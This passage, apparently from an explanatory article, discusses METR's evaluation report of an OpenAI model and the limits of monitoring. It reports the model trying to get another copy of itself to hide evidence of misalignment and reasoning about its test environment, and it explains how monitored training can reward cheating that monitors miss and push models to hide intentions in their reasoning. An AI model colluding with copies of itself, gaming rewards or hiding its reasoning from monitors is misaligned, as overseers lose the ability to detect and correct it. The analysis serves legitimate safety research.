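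The model's open misbehavior somewhat reassured METR, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if a future model seemed to misbehave much less. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

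Detected misbehaviour is also a proxy for misbehaviour in general. If developers reward a model whenever their monitors find nothing, and the monitors regularly miss one recognisable kind of cheating, the model can earn the maximum reward by cheating in that way, just as the AI can by calling code correct when the engineer has overlooked its bugs. This is presumably why METR praises OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training would put more pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. A drop in the number of incidents would be evidence of less misbehaviour only if the monitoring had stayed as hard to fool as before, and METR says that an ordinary test before release cannot establish that.
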